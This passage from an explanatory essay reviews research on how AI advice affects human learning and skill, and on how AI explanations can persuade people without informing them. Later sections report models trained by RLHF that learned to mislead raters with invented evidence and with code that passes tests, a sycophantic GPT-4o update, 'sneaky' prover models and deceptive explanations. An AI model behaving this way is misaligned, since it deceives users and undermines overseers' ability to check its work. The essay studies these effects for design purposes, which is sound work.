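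The surviving ideas had no names, so the researchers taught them through puzzles. In one position, most players would capture on the side of the board where the enemy king is exposed. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and slowly regroups on the other side.

Four leading grandmasters took part, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four ideas, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same ideas. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move. The number of puzzles and the reported percentages imply these scores:

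| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 to 24. But the first grandmaster accounts for five of the 11 additional right answers. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier.

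Even if the grandmasters really improved, they might not have learned the particular ideas. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may simply expect its answer to be a quiet, surprising move. When Schut and colleagues taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, they dealt with this problem by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. A similar test for people would be to give some grandmasters puzzles on ideas they hadn't studied.

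The study shows that an idea can be taken from a network's internal numbers and put in a form that experts can study. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood some of the plans and found them unusual. The study can't establish how much such lessons help or whether they improve a player's results. The preprint said the results "show" an improvement. The peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), says a little more cautiously that they "suggest" one.

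### When the AI does the practice

The grandmasters had to attempt each puzzle before they saw a solution, but students with a chatbot can ask for the solution straight away. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects learning in a trial with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students used an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had only their usual materials. All the students then took an exam without AI.

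Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam as those without AI. The tutor therefore avoided most of the harm, but the higher practice scores didn't turn into extra skill. Besides designing the tutor to give hints, the researchers had given it the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, whereas the ordinary chatbot often got the maths wrong.

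Adults learning a skill at work can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin describe an experiment at Anthropic with 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, who had to use a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant and half coded by hand. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. In a quiz without AI straight afterwards, they averaged 50%, against 67% for the other group.

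The programmers who used AI and did well in the quiz tended to ask the assistant about concepts or get it to explain its code, while those who handed over the whole task did badly. This fits the finding that people learn from explanations when they still have to make the decision. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway.

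General assistants now offer tutoring modes meant to encourage this kind of use, such as the study mode OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025. The Turkish trial is only indirect evidence about these modes. Its tutor had teachers' notes for every problem, while a general assistant must handle any problem a student brings. Students can also turn the tutoring mode off when homework is due.

Companies can't tell from their usage records whether such modes work, because the records capture tasks and outputs but not whether users could now do the tasks alone (Fan, 2026, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*). Fan proposes randomly varying whether an assistant gives answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation, then linking consenting users' records to separate tests of their skill. Until someone does this, she argues, nobody can say whether AI is reducing people's skills across the population.

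### Losing a skill and inheriting a bias

The students and programmers failed to gain a skill, and experts might lose one they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before it was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

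A fall of that size would matter to patients, since a missed adenoma can develop into cancer. The comparison included 1,443 examinations, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, so something else may have changed when the centres introduced the AI, such as the mix of patients or the doctors' workload. A trial could settle this by giving the AI to some centres at random, then comparing how doctors at all the centres perform without it.

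People can also pick up an AI's mistakes and keep making them after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked 175 students to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. For some students, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive. The AI gave the wrong answer for every sample with 40% dark cells and the right answer for all the others. After 60 samples with the AI, the students classified 25 without it.

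| What students knew about the AI | Errors on 40%-dark samples, with AI | Errors on 40%-dark samples, after AI | Errors on 60%-dark samples, after AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% | 3% |
| "80% of the recommendations … are correct" | 20% | 13% | 3% |
| "20% of the recommendations … are wrong" | 13% | 7% | 5% |

Samples with 40% and 60% dark cells should be about equally hard, since each has a 60–40 split. But students who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy made many more mistakes on the kind it had got wrong than on the other kind, even when they later worked without it. They knew it made mistakes, and estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the true 17% than either other group's estimate.

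The warning about errors seems to have helped while the AI was present. Afterwards, the three groups no longer differed significantly, so this experiment is weak evidence that a warning prevents people from inheriting a bias. The students also did not clearly extend the bias to new cases. When a sample was half dark and half light, students without a warning followed the AI's earlier pattern 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

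Vicente and Matute report that a more general warning about errors and bias did reduce inherited bias in a second experiment. In a third, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked without AI, so a warning may reduce the damage from a biased AI without removing it. The students could have avoided every mistake by applying a rule they already knew. A trainee who is still learning what a melanoma looks like has no such rule, so she might find an AI's consistent mistake much harder to notice.

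### Speed now or skill later

Learning usually takes time that a person could save by accepting the AI's answer. Whether it is worth the time depends on how often she will need the skill. If she expects *n* similar tasks, the AI will fail on a share *q* of them, and knowing how to do the task saves her *b* minutes each time it fails, then learning repays an extra *c* minutes of effort when

*n* × *q* × *b* > *c*.

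Suppose a programmer needs an extra hour to learn a library, the AI's code fails on one task in 20, and knowing the library saves her 20 minutes each time it fails. On average, she recovers the hour after 60 tasks. She could reasonably skip learning the library for a weekend project, but not if she will maintain the code for years. This calculation holds only if she notices when the AI's code is wrong. If she needs to know the library to notice, the harm from not learning it could be much greater than the lost time.

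A patient who will choose a blood thinner once has little reason to become good at assessing stroke risk, but he does need to understand his own options. An experienced accountant might let an AI format her reports for the same reason she no longer does long division by hand. A trainee doctor has less freedom to skip the learning, because her future patients will depend on skills she can only build through practice, and her hospital may rely on her to catch the AI's errors.

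People don't always have to choose between speed and skill. In the nutrition experiments, explanations without recommendations improved both immediate and later decisions, and explanations that drew a contrast with a likely mistake taught people more without making them less accurate. If a design slows people down, an organisation could use it for only some of the work. For example, a hospital might have its doctors read every tenth scan before opening the AI's answer, which would give them regular practice and let the hospital check whether their unaided accuracy was falling.

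## Experiments on explanations that persuade without informing

The students who inherited an AI's bias saw only its answers. They might have been even more willing to accept the wrong answers if the AI had also given reasons for them. Some psychologists have claimed that a reason can persuade people even when it contains no information.

### Reasons with nothing in them

The claim goes back to a photocopier experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978). Two experimenters asked 120 people at a New York university whether they could use the machine first. Some people heard only the request, while others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine.

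| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 15 | 6 of 25 |
| Empty | 14 of 15 | 6 of 25 |
| Real | 15 of 16 | 10 of 24 |

The empty reason had no effect on large favours, and only five more people agreed to small ones when given it, yet popular accounts conclude that almost any reason will do. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (Gelman, 2024) estimates that the effects on small and large favours differ by 33 percentage points, with a standard error of 19, so the difference could be due to chance. One of the experimenters also knew what result the researchers expected.

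*Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985) reported three more studies at photocopiers. In the first, people agreed less often when the reason was "because I don't want to wait" than when it was "because I feel really sick", so they were paying attention to what they heard. The other two did not reproduce the original result, although Folkes had changed some of the wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, which is a much weaker claim than the popular one.

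In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had thirty people use a prototype that gave nutrition advice with a real explanation, an empty one or none. Those who saw empty explanations reported about as much trust as those who saw real ones. With so few people, the study could have missed a large difference, and it doesn't show whether empty explanations would have led anyone to follow bad advice.

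Explanations with plausible content are probably more dangerous than empty ones. When Jacobs and colleagues gave clinicians faulty advice about antidepressants, explanations that listed the patient's own features did the most harm.

### The feeling of understanding

An explanation can also make people think they understand something better than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, such as a zip or a flush toilet, and then to write out how the devices worked. People lowered their ratings after trying.

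In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues had people without technical training study SHAP explanations of single predictions to work out how a model behaved in general. The participants felt that they understood the model, but became less sure once they were tested on it. Few users of decision support take such a test. In a study by Hong and Roth, volunteers became much more confident about predicting GPT-4's answers after reading its explanations, although their accuracy hardly changed.

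### Good reasons for wrong answers

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si et al., 2024) tested whether a language model's explanations helped 80 people check factual claims. People who read the explanations worked faster than people who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. Showing arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but didn't make people significantly more accurate than using the search engine.

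Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated the effect of an AI's reasons from the effect of its verdicts. They asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also read a reason written by GPT-3. For example, the AI wrongly confirmed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza", and gave details of a nationwide bus tour as its reason.

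When an AI wrongly called false headlines true without giving a reason, it raised belief in them by 0.71 points. Adding a reason raised belief by another 0.32 points (*p* = 0.009). When the AI wrongly called true headlines false, adding a reason lowered belief in them further.

Danry and colleagues have weaker evidence for the claim in their title, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, because they measured how far people moved their ratings. On a five-point scale, someone who already rates a true headline 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but down three after a deceptive one. Honest explanations may have had less effect because people needed less correcting.

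Some of the deceptive reasons would not have supported the verdict even if they had been true. For false headlines, these invalid reasons raised belief 0.35 points less than logically valid ones did (*p* = 0.02), a difference about as large as the gain from adding a reason. This is more evidence that people attend to the content of an explanation. However, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the headlines with valid reasons may have been easier to believe anyway.

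People who said they knew more about a topic were more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. They rated their knowledge after seeing the explanation, so the explanation may have made them feel they knew more.

An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covered trivia questions. One printed example has its labels reversed. It treats "the black box in a plane is black" as true and calls an explanation deceptive for correctly stating that the box is bright orange. The 2025 results use only the headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them.

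### Length and confidence

Long explanations can make people more confident in an answer without making them better at judging whether it is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that a language model had answered each of 40 questions correctly. For 179 of them, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure the model sounded.

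People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer, and least confident when the model gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. On AUC, which measures this ability, their estimates scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase, while guessing would score 0.5. The models' internal probabilities did much better, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78.

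People responded to how sure the model sounded, so Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which its wording matched its internal probability. In these cases, people's confidence was a better guide to whether the model's answer was right. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, probably because they lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model's.

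### A test of reasoning traces

Some products show users a model's chain of thought (also called a reasoning trace) or a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people spot wrong answers. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They expected the graduates to be able to follow an explanation but not to solve most of the problems.

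Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants received $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer, and each of the other four also saw either R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Other models wrote the summaries and arguments.

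| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

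False trust is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It would be 50% for someone who accepted everything.

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade without informing, and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right from wrong. But their figures don't fit this well. False trust was highest when people saw no explanation. People who read the full reasoning accepted more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and about the same share of wrong ones. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was as large as it was for people who read both sides.

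People shown arguments for and against did accept wrong answers least often, which could matter most where errors are dangerous. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is about seven percentage points. The fall from 54.2% to 46.9% is about that size, so chance could easily produce it. The main results include no significance tests. As in the house-price experiment, the AI was wrong half the time, which favours a design that makes people doubt it. If the AI were usually right, showing its full reasoning might lead to more correct judgements than showing arguments for and against.

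Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The reported percentages imply the following rates.

| Explanation | Rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted when rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted when rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 57% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 64% | 71% | 18% |
| Argument for the answer | 83% | 60% | 50% |
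| Arguments for and against | 72% | 45% | 50% |

When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 89% of right answers but caught only about one in six wrong ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 53% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. The pattern was weaker with summaries. With two-sided arguments, however, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they found the explanation helpful.

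This result means that a company can't treat a "helpful" rating as a sign that a user has understood the reasoning well enough to check it. It doesn't prove that helpful-sounding reasoning caused the errors, because participants rated an explanation after judging the answer, and someone who has just decided that an answer is wrong is unlikely to praise the reasoning behind it.

### Explanations designed to mislead

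An attacker could change only the explanation an AI gives for a wrong answer. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tested how people would respond. They showed 205 people 40 questions each, on subjects from medicine to law. Ten came with a right answer and a valid explanation, and the other 30 with a wrong answer and an explanation written to defend it. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating.

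In about 65% of cases, participants named the explanation as their main reason. Their trust in these cases averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they named prior knowledge instead, the averages were 4.47 and 5.76. Prior knowledge seems to help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they may also have named it because they had noticed a mistake.

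Across all the questions, participants trusted wrong answers about 0.37 points less than right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. The difference was much larger on easy questions, where trust averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, participants trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones.

The experiment had no group that saw wrong answers without explanations, so it can't show how much trust the explanations added. It also measured the trust people reported, rather than whether they acted on the answers. Even so, it suggests that people's own judgement would do little to protect them if someone tampered with explanations on a subject they didn't know.

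### How training can reward convincing errors

Explanations can become misleading even without an attacker. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. This training rewards correct answers only to the extent that raters can recognise them.

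Suppose an AI is right 60% of the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. They approve 72% of its answers overall. If training raises the AI's accuracy to 70%, approval rises by two points. If training instead makes its wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 70% of them, approval rises by four points. In general,

approval = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*,

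where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *a* and *b* are the shares of right and wrong answers that raters approve. Each extra point of accuracy adds (*a* − *b*) points of approval, while each extra point on *b* adds (1 − *p*). Training for approval therefore pays more for persuasion than for accuracy whenever the gap between *a* and *b* is smaller than the AI's error rate, assuming that both are equally easy to improve. Nobody has to want a deceptive AI for this to happen.

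Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested the idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using models that are now old. People judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, both answers to questions about long texts and computer programs, with three to ten minutes for each judgement. The training didn't make the model more accurate at either task, but it made people more likely to accept its wrong outputs, by 24 percentage points for the questions and 18 for the programs. The model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people tried.

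The public saw a milder form of the problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model agreed with users too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that had limited such flattery. Palod and colleagues suggest that training for approval also explains why one-sided arguments are so persuasive, but they didn't test this.

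### Training for checkability

Developers can reward a model for solutions that a weaker model, the checker, can verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a large model to play two roles. In the "helpful" role it earned a reward for correct solutions that the checker accepted, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the checker accepted. The researchers then trained the checker to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and repeated the process. As the checker learned to catch more of the sneaky solutions, the helpful ones had to become easier to verify.

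People with limited time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training progressed. But when the researchers trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to check.

The checkable model gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely for correctness. More dangerously, the same process also created a model that got better at deceiving people, who became worse at judging its sneaky solutions as training went on. Developers would have to make sure they released only the helpful version.

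Kirchner and colleagues could train the checker because every maths problem had a known answer and a solution whose steps anyone could follow. A forecast of whether a patient will have a stroke has neither. The experiment is therefore encouraging for maths and perhaps programming, but gives little reason to expect the same success with diagnoses or predictions.

### What persuasion experiments add

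In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about political issues. The models were most persuasive when they packed their messages with facts and evidence. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and instructing it how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both methods had a larger effect than tailoring messages to the individual. Where they made a model more persuasive, they also tended to make its claims less accurate.

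*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

A model can change someone's opinion without misleading her. Whether to raise a tax depends partly on values, and a person who changes her mind after learning relevant facts may be better informed. A donation is a real decision, but the amount raised doesn't show whether the donors made a mistake. In decision support, researchers need to know how good a person's choice is when the AI is wrong, and they can't learn that from an average change of opinion.

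Participants in persuasion experiments talk with a model whose task is to change their minds, whereas a doctor usually sees an explanation from a system that she expects to help her. She might be less guarded as a result, or more critical because she knows the subject. The most relevant finding for decision support is that dense factual detail persuades people even as the facts become less reliable. Many designers would add the same kind of detail to make an explanation more informative.

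### When persuasion helps

Persuasion can make people more accurate if the AI is usually right. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory people believed reduced their belief in it by about 20% on average. The lay people who judged photographs of moles also gained most overall from written reasons, even though these led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

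The benefit depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount, and accepting a wrong answer is *k* times as harmful as rejecting a right one. The explanation then reduces harm only if

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

If wrongly dismissing a melanoma is nine times as bad as sending a healthy patient for another test, an AI that reassures patients has to be right more than 90% of the time.

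An AI can also meet that standard on average but fail it for some groups of patients. A persuasive explanation would then do harm in the cases where the doctor's own judgement was most valuable. If a hospital employs the doctor to catch errors, an explanation that makes her agree with the AI more often undermines that role, even if her overall accuracy rises.

### Tests a designer can run

A designer can test whether an AI's explanations persuade without informing by collecting cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong, and having it explain its answer to each. The designer then randomly assigns people to see the answers with or without the explanations, and records how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Explanations that inform people should widen the gap between these two rates instead of just raising both.

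It is best to use mistakes the AI actually makes, as Palod and colleagues did. If it rarely makes any, the designer can instruct it to defend a wrong answer, but people may find an artificial mistake easier or harder to spot than a real one. The designer would also need about 800 judgements of wrong answers in each group, or more if each person judges several, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 54% to 47%.

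Two further groups can show what makes an explanation persuasive. The first reads an explanation of the same length that contains no useful information, such as a general description of the software. If this group accepts the AI's answers as often as people who read the real explanation, the real explanation's content may be adding little. The second group reads a much shorter version of the real explanation. If they tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones as well as readers of the full version do, but feel less confident, the extra length only increased confidence.

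Designers can run a simpler test before any of this. They have the AI write the strongest argument for each possible answer, hide which answer it would give, and ask people to pick the right one. If these people do no better than others who see only the question, the explanations don't contain information they can use. Developers who train a model on users' ratings should repeat these tests after each update, because the model may have learned to make its mistakes more convincing.
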